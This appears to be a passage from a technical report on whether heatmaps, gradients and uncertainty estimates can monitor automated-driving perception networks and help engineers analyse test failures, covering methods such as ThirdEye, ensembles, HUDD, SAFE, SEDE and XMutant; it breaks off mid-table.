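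An explanation that covers more than half of the image of a handwritten digit is not very informative. FaVeX therefore separates the pixels for which it found a counterexample from those for which the verifier timed out. Of the 457 pixels in the average digit explanation, 207 had a counterexample and 249 were unresolved. These averages come from only three images per data set. At 109 minutes per image, explaining 10,000 images would take one graphics processor about two years.

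The large network was also a favourable case, since its developers had trained it specifically for provable robustness. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, published in November 2026, confirms that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. It adds that finding the smallest sufficient explanation for a general network belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP-complete ones. Faster computers alone are therefore unlikely to make exact answers practical.

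Another option is to choose a network that is easier to verify. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of many small networks, each of which takes a single input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to reduce the number of verifier calls from exponential to logarithmic. The basic form of this model is poorly suited to camera images because a single pixel means little without its neighbours.

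Even for a network small enough to verify, each of these proofs covers only small changes to one image. If a pedestrian takes a step or the light fades, many pixels can change by far more than 1%, so the next camera image may lie outside the proven region.

A sound verifier accounts for the silent wheelchair feature by calculating how high its input $z_{ij}$ could rise within the permitted region. If $z_{ij}$ is −3 and the permitted changes can raise it by at most 1, the feature stays inactive and the proof is valid, whatever the value of $W$. But the image of the wheelchair user lies outside the region, so the proof does not cover it. To cover it, engineers would need a precondition that describes all images of wheelchair users, which is the kind of specification they already lacked.

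## Can gradients and heatmaps show when a network is uncertain?

Formal proofs cover only small changes to single images, so a perception network on the road will process many images that nobody has verified or tested. Developers can add a runtime monitor, a component that runs alongside the network and flags outputs that the vehicle should not trust. The monitor needs a signal that rises when the network is likely to be wrong, and researchers have tried to get one from heatmaps and gradients.

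### Why the network's own score is a poor guide

Classifiers and detectors already output scores that look like confidences. In a calibrated detector, about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Engineers test this by sorting outputs into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here ECE is the expected calibration error and $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$. If 100 boxes have an average confidence of 0.9 but only 70 are correct, the gap in that bin is 0.2. Abrecht and colleagues point out that deep networks' confidences are typically poorly calibrated, and that a correction fitted to familiar data works less well on data unlike the training set. The confidence score is therefore least reliable on unfamiliar data, where a monitor most needs it.

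Calibration alone is not enough to identify a detector's errors either. A detector that gives every box a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help distinguish the wrong boxes from the correct ones.

Uncertainty also has different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If fog reduces a pedestrian to a few grey pixels, more training images of the same kind will not make clear what those pixels show. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, for example when the training set contains no wheelchair users, and more data can reduce it. Abrecht and colleagues also mention ontological uncertainty, which concerns things entirely missing from the developers' understanding of the world and may be impossible to quantify.

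There are two standard ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design but different random starting weights. If $N$ networks each predict a value $\mu_n$ with a noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n\sigma_n^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n(\mu_n-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

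Suppose two networks estimate the distance to a pedestrian as 18 and 22 metres, each with a variance of 1. The noise term is 1 and the disagreement term is 4, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic. The disagreement term can understate epistemic uncertainty, because networks trained on the same images can give the same wrong answer in cases those images don't cover.

### Turning a heatmap into an anomaly score

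Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor on the assumption that a driving network produces unusual heatmaps before it fails. The network, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle $f(x)$. ThirdEye uses SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for 20 copies of the image with random noise $\varepsilon_i$ added:

$$\hat h(x)=\frac1{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_i)}{\partial x}$$

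Stocco and colleagues chose SmoothGrad partly because they believed Grad-CAM does not work for networks that output a number instead of a class. But Grad-CAM needs only an output with a gradient, so it could also supply the heatmaps.

The monitor then reduces each heatmap to one score, which can be the average heat, the average change since the previous heatmap, or the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs. This one learns from heatmaps of normal driving and tends to rebuild unusual ones badly. ThirdEye takes the highest or the average score in each window of about one second. It fits a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving, without needing examples of failures, and raises an alarm when a window's score is above the 95th percentile.

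Averaging the heat in a heatmap discards its location. If the heat moves from the lane markings to the trees and the total stays the same, so does the score. The published formula for the change between heatmaps has the same weakness, because it averages signed differences, so gains cancel losses. The software may use absolute values instead, since a gamma distribution allows only positive scores. Stocco and colleagues also expect heat to become weaker and more scattered before a failure, yet the alarm goes off when the score is high. The average may therefore predict failures for a different reason from the one they give.

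They tested the monitor in a driving simulator, where a failure meant that the car left the track. The network had learned to drive in sunshine. They ran 51 laps in darkness, rain, snow or fog, and 20 laps in sunshine with deliberately defective versions of the network. These laps produced 349 failures in total. The baseline, SelfOracle, applies an autoencoder to the camera images and does not use the driving network.

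Across warning times of one to three seconds, the version of ThirdEye that tracks changes predicted an average of 99% of failures and SelfOracle 86%. With the defective networks, the figures were 100% and 74%. The camera images looked normal on those laps and the fault lay in the network, so the result suggests that gradients contain information the images lack. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) had already found that a second network predicted a steering network's errors better from its heatmaps than from the camera images.

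### How ThirdEye compares with ensembles

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ThirdEye with standard uncertainty estimators on the same kinds of laps. Tonella and Stocco had also worked on ThirdEye. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicts. The $F_3$ score combines them and gives recall nine times the weight:

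$$\frac1{F_3}=\frac1{10}\cdot\frac1{\text{precision}}+\frac9{10}\cdot\frac1{\text{recall}}$$

The table shows averages over all conditions, so the $F_3$ scores do not follow exactly from the other columns.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | $F_3$ | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | About 105 times that of an ensemble |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 12.8 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% | 13.6 ms |
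| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 17.7 ms |

Ensembles clearly performed best, and SelfOracle did better than ThirdEye, reversing their ranking in the 2022 study, where ThirdEye had an $F_3$ of 85% and SelfOracle 57%. Grewal and colleagues matched the time windows to the actual frame rate of each simulation, counted 265 failures and reported each monitor at its best threshold. If such changes can reverse a ranking, neither study is enough to tell how well ThirdEye would perform elsewhere.

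ThirdEye has a practical advantage because it works with the existing network, while an ensemble requires training several. The ensembles' speed also depends on DAVE-2 being small, at less than 5 megabytes. Five copies of a full-sized object detector take much more computation to run.

Research on monitors has since moved towards other internal signals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies monitors that use a network's internal representations to predict, image by image, when an automatically generated road map will be wrong. It also cites work that uses only the vehicle's state and the number of detected objects to predict when an automated system will disengage. A monitor based on heatmaps should therefore have to outperform both ensembles and simple signals like these.

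### Gradient size as a signal for object detectors

During training, a network's weights change in proportion to the gradient of a loss, which measures the difference between its output and the correct label. A badly wrong output usually produces a large gradient. The correct label is not available on the road, so Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, use the network's own prediction $\bar y$ as the label:

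$$g=\nabla_w\,\mathcal L\big(\hat y(x,w),\,\bar y\big)$$

This gradient is taken with respect to the weights $w$, whereas Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to activations. The weight gradient measures how much the network would have to change to become fully certain of its answer, but it doesn't produce a heatmap.

A classifier's last layer shows what the signal contains. Let $a$ be the activations entering that layer, $p$ the softmax values and $e$ a list with 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient is

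$$\lVert g\rVert=\lVert p-e\rVert\cdot\lVert a\rVert$$

If $\lVert a\rVert=10$, softmax values of 0.95 and 0.05 give a gradient of about 0.7, and values of 0.6 and 0.4 give about 5.7. But a network that assigns 0.999 to the wrong class produces a gradient of only 0.014. The method can therefore miss confident mistakes, as can the softmax value.

For object detectors, Riedlinger and colleagues calculate the loss by comparing each predicted box with its candidate boxes, the overlapping proposals of the same class that the detector would normally discard as duplicates. If the predicted box served as the label for the whole image, the loss would penalise every other correct box. If the box were compared only with itself, the loss for its position would be zero. They compute gradients for the last two layers and for each part of the loss, then describe each gradient by six numbers, such as its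 largest value and its length. For the detector YOLOv3, this makes 36 numbers per box. A small second model, trained on labelled boxes, turns them into a probability that the box is correct.

The table shows how well different signals separated correct from false boxes. Each percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen correct box ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 50%. COCO contains everyday photographs, and KITTI contains street scenes. MetaDetect analyses the discarded duplicate boxes.

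| Signal for YOLOv3 | COCO | KITTI | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own score | 83.0% | 96.5% | 43 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 89.0% | 97.6% | 31 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 89.0% | 98.0% | 9 |
| Gradients | 88.1% | 98.0% | 35 (last layer only) |
| Dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect | 91.1% | 98.6% | Not reported |
| The same three plus gradients | 91.7% | 98.7% | Not reported |

Gradients performed about as well as the ensemble at almost four times the speed. The extra model does not explain the improvement over the detector's score, because the same kind of model trained on all the softmax values reached only 82.9% on COCO. Adding gradients to the other three methods improved the results slightly more, so gradients contain some information that the others lack. On a third data set, Pascal VOC, gradients also reduced the expected calibration error from 0.040 to 0.005.

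For safety, the result for pedestrians matters more than the average. The KITTI test images contained 1,152 pedestrians. At a threshold where the detector missed about 100 of them, using gradients instead of the detector's score avoided close to 100 false detections, and combining all the methods avoided about 250. The benefit shrank at thresholds with more than 200 misses. None of these methods creates new boxes, so they cannot recover a pedestrian if the detector proposed no box for that person.

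Riedlinger and colleagues did not test on unfamiliar objects, and they trained and tested the second model on different images from the same data set. In their preprint, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021) had warned that the model adds its own failure mode, with possibly fatal consequences in automated driving, and first needs extensive testing under changed conditions. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2023) extends gradient-based uncertainty to finding unfamiliar objects in segmented images.

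### Heatmaps trained to find unfamiliar images

*Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hornauer and Belagiannis, 2022) addresses out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. A second network, called a decoder, learns to produce heatmaps from the features and predicted class of a fixed classifier.

To train the decoder, they need a set of unfamiliar images $x_o$. For each one, they find the most similar training image $x_{i^*}$ of the class that the classifier predicts, measuring similarity by the activations of its second-to-last layer. The target heatmap is the difference between the two images after rescaling their pixel values:

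$$h_o=\mathrm{norm}(x_{i^*})-\mathrm{norm}(x_o)$$

For familiar images, the target is zero everywhere. In operation, the monitor takes the strongest colour channel at each pixel, averages these values over the image and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

The classifiers were trained on small photographs and tested with unfamiliar images, including scenery, textures and house numbers. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

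| Familiar data (all with ResNet classifiers) | Highest softmax value | Best other method | Trained heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55% | 37% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77% | 68% | 53% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88% | 61% | 55% |

The comparison favours the heatmaps, because their decoder was trained on 10,000 to 20,000 unfamiliar images and the other methods were trained on none. For one type of classifier, performance fell considerably when the decoder had fewer than 10,000 such images. Hornauer and Belagiannis did not compare their method with ensembles or dropout. Even in the best case, 15% of the unfamiliar images went undetected, and on the hardest data set more than half did.

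An unfamiliar object in a street scene is harder to detect than a wholly unfamiliar picture. If a wheelchair covers 1% of the image with a heat of 0.8 and the heat elsewhere is zero, the average is only 0.008. Weak heat spread over an ordinary background could easily exceed that. A monitor for driving would need to score regions separately, but Hornauer and Belagiannis leave object detection to future work.

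### Different ways to combine explanation and uncertainty

ThirdEye extracts uncertainty from an explanation, but engineers can also do the reverse and explain an uncertainty estimate. They could, for instance, apply Grad-CAM to the variance of an ensemble to see which part of a street scene the networks' predictions differ on. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a fuzzy-logic monitor for the same purpose. The heatmaps of Hornauer and Belagiannis also partly explain uncertainty, because they indicate where an image differs from familiar ones, but they do not show which pixels influenced the classifier's answer.

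An explanation can be uncertain even when the network's prediction is certain. The Oxford thesis *On the role of explainability and uncertainty in ensuring safety of AI* studies Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. Each set of weights drawn from this distribution can have a different explanation. For instance, all the drawn networks might detect a pedestrian, but some might rely on the head and others on the legs. The thesis combines these explanations into a single "covering explanation" with a probability that it holds for a randomly drawn set of weights.

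### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose that a network misperceives 1% of images, and that a monitor catches 90% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct images. Out of 10,000 images:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Network right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, with an error rate $\pi$, a catch rate $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of correct alarms is

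$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%. The share of correct alarms also falls as the network improves. If the network misperceives only 0.1% of images and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, fewer than 2% of the alarms are right.

The monitor is still useful, because the error rate among images without an alarm drops from 1% to about 0.1%. Whether its false alarms are acceptable depends on how the vehicle responds. At ten images per second, the example produces a false alarm about every two seconds. Recording these images for engineers to examine is easy, but braking each time would be dangerous, and unnecessary braking is a hazard in the SMIRK safety case. ThirdEye's threshold gives one false alarm in every 20 one-second windows of normal driving. The ensembles used a threshold of 99.9%, which corresponds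 to about one false alarm in 17 minutes.

### What a safety case must show about the monitor

A safety case that relies on a monitor must also include evidence about the monitor. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), argues that a detector of unfamiliar inputs needs a statistical analysis similar to that of the main network. The report rejects monitoring as a general substitute for guarantees about the network, because even a perfect monitor would only reveal failures without making them less frequent.

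If the monitor outputs a probability, the safety case has to show that this probability is calibrated under the conditions of use, and separately for safety-critical groups. A monitor can do well on average and still miss every error involving wheelchair users, and the network's own average miss rate can hide similar failures.

Such gaps are likely when the monitor shares the network's weaknesses. Gradient uncertainty uses the detector's own features and boxes, so it gives no warning about a wheelchair user whom the detector treats as background. An ensemble may not help either if all its networks learned from the same faulty labels. Cima and colleagues describe more independent monitors for a taxiing aircraft whose network finds the runway centreline. The aircraft stops if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far off course, if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network,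 or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The designers did not trust the autoencoder alone to ensure safety.

The alarm also has to come in time. Riedlinger and colleagues measured speeds equivalent to 23 milliseconds per image for YOLOv3 alone, 29 with gradients, 32 with dropout and 109 with five networks run one after another. A camera taking 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. At 90 km/h, a car travels 2.7 metres in 109 milliseconds. The timings come from a workstation graphics card, so a safety case would need measurements on the vehicle's own computer. The safety case also has to show that the vehicle can respond safely, and Cima and colleagues note that stopping may not be the safest response on a highway or a runway.

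Behaviour outside the training data is the hardest to demonstrate, because the developers have to choose the unfamiliar inputs for the test. Reducing an image to one score also limits what the test can show, because very different images can have the same score. An unusual score is evidence that the image is unusual, but an unusual image can also get a normal score.

Even a well-designed test leaves some doubt. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 independent test errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 82% to 95%. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) separates this statistical doubt from doubt about whether the evidence is valid for the claim. If all 100 errors occurred in dry weather, the interval does not apply to snow. Collecting another thousand errors in dry weather would narrow the interval, but it still would not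 apply to snow.

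## How do heatmaps help engineers analyse test results?

Unlike a runtime monitor, engineers who analyse test results have the correct labels and plenty of time. They can use heatmaps to look for the cause of one wrong output, to sort thousands of failures into groups, or to decide what to test next.

### One image at a time

*Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues, 2021) studies a small classifier for a fixed camera in a pedestrian underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden. The classifier sorts images into "pedestrian", "dog walker", "bicyclist" and "empty". Its operational design domain is daytime, and it classified 80% of the daytime test images correctly.

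In one daytime image, the network classified a dog walker as a bicyclist with 99.6% confidence. The heatmap highlighted the area around the dog, so the network had apparently used the right part of the image but misclassified it. Borg and colleagues suspect that the dog walker's position contributed to the error, because most dog walkers in the training images are on the pavement rather than in the cycle lane.

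The network also misclassified a pedestrian as a bicyclist in a night-time image, which was outside its design domain. This time the heatmap highlighted the whole kerb. The researchers then checked the training images and found many tiny bicyclists at the far end of the tunnel, and several images with a dark puddle along the kerb. Their explanation is that the network had learned to associate the puddle with bicyclists, and that the sharp shadows at night looked like water. This is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done by adding a puddle to an image of the empty underpass.

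Because the camera never moves, they could also average the heatmaps over the whole test set. The average showed heat in the top right corner and high on the left wall. They found nothing in the training images that explained it and took it as another sign of biased data. Grad-CAM itself could also be the cause, since it put heat on regions that a blinded network could not use. On a moving vehicle, an average map would be harder to interpret because the same pixel shows a different part of the scene in each image.

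### Comparing heatmaps with labelled boxes

Borg and colleagues propose automating this kind of inspection. In one image, the network correctly reported a pedestrian with 98.9% confidence, but the heat did not overlap the labelled box around the person. They argue that such a test should fail even though the output is right. They leave the exact criterion open and suggest that the tolerance could depend on the size of the box. One simple option is the share of the heat $H$ that falls inside the box $B$:

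$$s=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B}H_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}}$$

Suppose that an engineer runs 1,000 pedestrian images through a classifier, makes a heatmap for whichever class the network chose, and counts the heat as "inside" if $s$ is at least 0.5:

| | Heat inside the box | Heat outside the box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 850 | 80 | 930 |
| Output wrong | 40 | 30 | 70 |

In this example, an ordinary test finds 70 failures, and the heatmap test flags another 80 images that the network got right. The network is wrong on 27% of the images with heat outside the box and on 4.5% of the others, so the position of the heat is related to errors. If the two rates were equal, the engineer would have less reason to trust the heatmap test.

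| Result | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Right, inside | The network probably used the pedestrian, perhaps only one part | In a sample of images, cover the head or legs and run the network again |
| Right, outside | The network may rely on the surroundings | Cover the hot region; if the output changes, look for the same cue in the training images |
| Wrong, inside | The network found the pedestrian but misread the evidence, as with the dog walker | Check the label, make a second heatmap for "pedestrian", and look for similar training images |
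| Wrong, outside | Something else drove the output, as the kerb may have done, or the pedestrian was barely visible | Remove whatever is in the hot region and run the network again; check the pedestrian's size and visibility |

Heatmaps are most useful for the 80 images in the "right, outside" group, because an ordinary test counts them as passes. This group also includes most of the false alarms. Some surroundings are legitimate evidence, such as a zebra crossing, and small objects can fail for technical reasons. VGG-16's cells are 16 pixels wide, and enlarging the map spreads one hot cell over an area 32 pixels wide. A box 8 pixels wide and 20 tall then contains at most about 38% of the heat, so a distant pedestrian would fail the heatmap test even if the network relied only on the pedestrian.

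The test cannot be applied to an image of an empty road because the image has no box. Yet unnecessary braking is one of the two hazards in the SMIRK safety case. Borg and colleagues planned to try their idea next on a pedestrian emergency-braking system, but the later SMIRK safety case does not use the idea.

### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole test set

Checking heatmaps against boxes finds suspicious images but does not group them by cause. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, including those the network classifies correctly, and links similar heatmaps in a graph. The eigenvalues of a matrix describing the graph indicate the number of groups. For example, if four are close to zero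 and the fifth is much larger, there are about four groups. An analyst then looks at examples from each group.

One study applied SpRAy to an older type of classifier, not a deep network, using a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier's heatmaps for "horse" fell into four groups. In one group, the heat lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one for upright images and one for wide images, it lay on a source tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag.

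Clark and colleagues doubt only the highlighting in this watermark case, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the images. They got the idea of cutting out the tag from the heatmaps. Removing it weakened the "horse" output considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". These results are evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, even if the heatmaps were misleading.

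SpRAy also exposed a cue that researchers had missed when they inspected a deep network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. In the "aeroplane" class, it found a distinct group of heatmaps with heat along the image borders. The network accepted only square images, so the software had padded the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

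### HUDD: grouping failures by cause

Safety analysis mainly concerns wrong outputs. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) introduced HUDD, which clusters only the images that a network gets wrong. They developed it at the University of Luxembourg with IEE, a supplier of sensors that monitor drivers and passengers.

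HUDD first computes an LRP heatmap for each layer of the network, for every failure image. These are much more detailed than the maps that people look at. For one layer of the classifier AlexNet, the heatmap has 169 positions in each of 256 feature maps. Since the feature maps stay separate, two images with heat in the same place can still have different heatmaps if the network responded to different patterns there.

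Fahmy and colleagues rejected Grad-CAM on the grounds that it does not work with convolutional layers. That is mistaken, but LRP does have the advantage of scoring every neuron in every layer.

The second step measures how far apart the heatmaps are. After rescaling each layer's values to between 0 and 1, HUDD takes the Euclidean distance between images $a$ and $b$:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(H^a_{ij}-H^b_{ij}\big)^2}$$

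Take three heatmaps with four cells each:

$$H^a=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad H^b=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad H^c=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The distance is 0.14 between $a$ and $b$ and 1.28 between $a$ and $c$, so HUDD would group $a$ with $b$ but not with $c$. Separating $c$ would be a mistake if a shadow caused all three failures but fell on a different part of the face in $c$, because the distance compares the heatmaps cell by cell.

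In the third step, each image starts as its own cluster. HUDD repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. To decide where to stop, it tracks a weighted average distance for $K$ clusters:

$$\mathrm{WICD}=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{|C_j|}{|C|}\,\mathrm{ICD}_j$$

Here $|C_j|$ is the number of images in cluster $j$, $|C|$ the number of failure images and $\mathrm{ICD}_j$ the average distance between pairs of images in the cluster. HUDD picks the number of clusters beyond which adding more hardly lowers this value. It repeats the procedure for every layer and keeps the layer with the lowest value.

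Engineers then look at a few images from each cluster and try to identify what the images have in common. For a network that sorts a driver's gaze into eight directions, some clusters contained eyes with barely visible pupils, and others contained gazes close to the boundary between two directions. Another contained eyes looking straight ahead. Retraining cannot fix that failure because the developers' specification did not include a class for that direction.

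Finally, HUDD selects new training images from a large unlabelled pool. It assigns pool images to the cluster with the most similar failure image, up to a quota for each cluster. With the published settings, the quota is about 30% of the cluster's size, so a cluster of 500 failures gets about 150 new images. Engineers label only the selected images. HUDD duplicates those from small clusters until all clusters have equal weight, then trains the network further on these and the original images.

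### SAFE: better clusters without the network's internals

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same group, replaces the heatmaps with activations from a separate network. The method, SAFE, passes the failure images through VGG-16, a publicly available network trained to classify everyday photographs. It reduces VGG-16's activations to 256 numbers per image and clusters these with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions of any shape. SAFE therefore needs only the images that the tested network got wrong.

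The two papers report results for the same six networks. In the "Random images" baseline, engineers label randomly chosen pool images, the same number as for HUDD.

| Network's task | Failure images | HUDD clusters | Accuracy before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
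| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

HUDD raised head-pose accuracy by 24 percentage points, but randomly selected images raised it by 22. In all six cases, HUDD's advantage over random selection was about two points or less. Where accuracy had much room to improve, most of the improvement came from simply adding images.

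HUDD and SAFE keep the test images out of the training set but use the network's failures on them to choose new training images. The researchers then measure the improvement on the same test set, so a safety case would need a fresh test set to support a claim about the retrained network.

For the safety analysis, the quality of the clusters matters more than accuracy after retraining. The researchers used simulated faces, for which they knew the head angle, how far the eyes were open and other parameters. They listed parameter values likely to cause failures, such as the boundary between two gaze directions. They considered a cluster to have a plausible cause if one of these parameters varied much less within the cluster than among all failures and its average there was close to a listed value.

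| Measure | Method | Gaze direction | Open or closed eyes | Head pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters with a plausible cause | HUDD | 86% | 57% | 88% |
| | SAFE | 86% | 100% | 90% |
| Listed values that some cluster captured | HUDD | 71% | 50% | 60% |
| | SAFE | 92% | 64% | 80% |

By this later measure, HUDD missed between 29% and 50% of the distinct causes of errors, although Fahmy and colleagues had written in 2020 that it identified all of them. SAFE was also faster. It took at most 3.5 minutes to extract its features, while HUDD's heatmaps took between 16 and 65 minutes and up to 79 gigabytes of memory.

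Attaoui and colleagues also asked 19 doctoral students to identify what the images in a cluster had in common. The students answered correctly 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, but five images seem to be enough. At five images per cluster, an engineer using HUDD would inspect 80 of the 5,371 gaze failures. The students chose from a list of possible answers, which is easier than naming an unexpected cause.

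SAFE and HUDD differ in their clustering algorithm as well as in their input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of heatmaps. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) tried 99 combinations of inputs and algorithms on six networks. They created failures with known causes by adding noise or blur, darkening or shrinking the picture, covering the face with a hand or mask, adding one of two kinds of glasses, or placing an unfamiliar object on the car seat. In a perfectly pure cluster, all the failures have the same cause.

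General image features such as SAFE's, used without extra training, gave a median purity of 80%. Heatmaps and the compressed images from an autoencoder together gave 65%. The researchers think heatmaps cannot capture a cause that affects every pixel. Two blurred faces may have heat on different features and so end up in different clusters, even though blur caused both failures.

This put heatmaps at a disadvantage in the experiment, because 24 of the 29 combinations of network and cause involved noise, blur, darkness or shrinking, which affect the whole image. Heatmaps might do better where failures come from one small part of a street scene. Still, SAFE had already outperformed HUDD on causes such as gaze angle and head position, so there is little evidence that heatmaps are a better way to group failures.

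### SEDE: describing failures in words and numbers

An engineer still has to work out what the photographs in a cluster have in common, and may notice that all the heads face left but overlook that the light always comes from one side. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* with SEDE, which turns HUDD's clusters into rules about simulator settings.

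SEDE starts with a cluster of real photographs that the network got wrong. A genetic algorithm repeatedly alters a simulator's settings until the simulator produces varied images whose heatmaps resemble those in the cluster. Two more searches look for images that make the network fail and for similar images that it gets right. A rule-learning program then finds settings that separate the failures from the successes. For example, one rule might be that the network fails when the head turns by more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees.

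The researchers tested SEDE on two head-pose networks and one for facial landmarks. Out of 31 clusters, it produced rules for 26. In one of the other five, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. They then generated 500 new images for each rule:

| Network | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy on images that match a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
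| Head pose, more realistic simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Facial landmarks | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, accuracy was significantly lower than on random images. This is a stronger check than a person's impression of a cluster, because new images can refute a rule's prediction.

Retraining also worked better with images generated from the rules than with images selected by HUDD. The generated images raised accuracy on real photographs by 4.5 to 18.7 percentage points, whereas HUDD's selection reduced it for two of the three networks. The head-pose results come from photographs of a single person, so they are weak evidence about drivers in general. SEDE is also slow, with average search times totalling about 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 with the more realistic one.

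SAFE gave the best clusters and SEDE gave the most usable descriptions, but none of these papers compares the two directly. Attaoui and colleagues suggest combining SEDE with the best clustering method from their 2023 study, which does not use heatmaps.

### Using heatmaps to find new failures

HUDD, SAFE and SEDE start with failures that testers have already found. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses heatmaps to search for new ones. Its driving tests define each simulated road by points along the road's centre line. Moving a point changes the curve, and the test fails if the car leaves the road. The baseline, DeepJanus, moves points at random.

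XMutant computes a heatmap over the driving network's input and converts it into a weight for each point that defines the road. Points near hot regions are more likely to move, and the heatmap also guides the direction in which they move. The simulator then runs the car on the new road, and this repeats until the car fails or time runs out. With half as many iterations as DeepJanus, XMutant exposed up to 27% more driving failures and was up to twice as fast. For handwritten digits, it exposed up to 125% more failures.

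Heatmaps do not need to be faithful for this use. A misleading heatmap may waste simulation time, but the simulation still shows whether the car left the road, much as the verifier in ViTaX catches the effects of a poor ranking. The digit and text tests are less reliable because they need a correct label. If a changed "3" now looks like an "8", a network that classifies it as "8" has not failed. Human assessors judged about 90% of XMutant's failure-inducing inputs valid but found that only about 70% kept their original label.

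Engineers cannot estimate the failure rate on the road from the share of failures in such a search, because the search targets difficult cases. A search that finds no failures also does not prove that none exist.

### From a failure cluster to a triggering condition

A failure cluster becomes useful to the safety case when engineers can place it in the ISO 21448 model. The cause they name is a candidate triggering condition, and they have to work out the rest of the chain. The table uses two examples from the Luxembourg group, the hypothetical SEDE rule, applied to a system that warns inattentive drivers, and a cluster from a network that classifies who or what is on a car seat.

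| Step in the model | Inattentive driver | Occupied seat |
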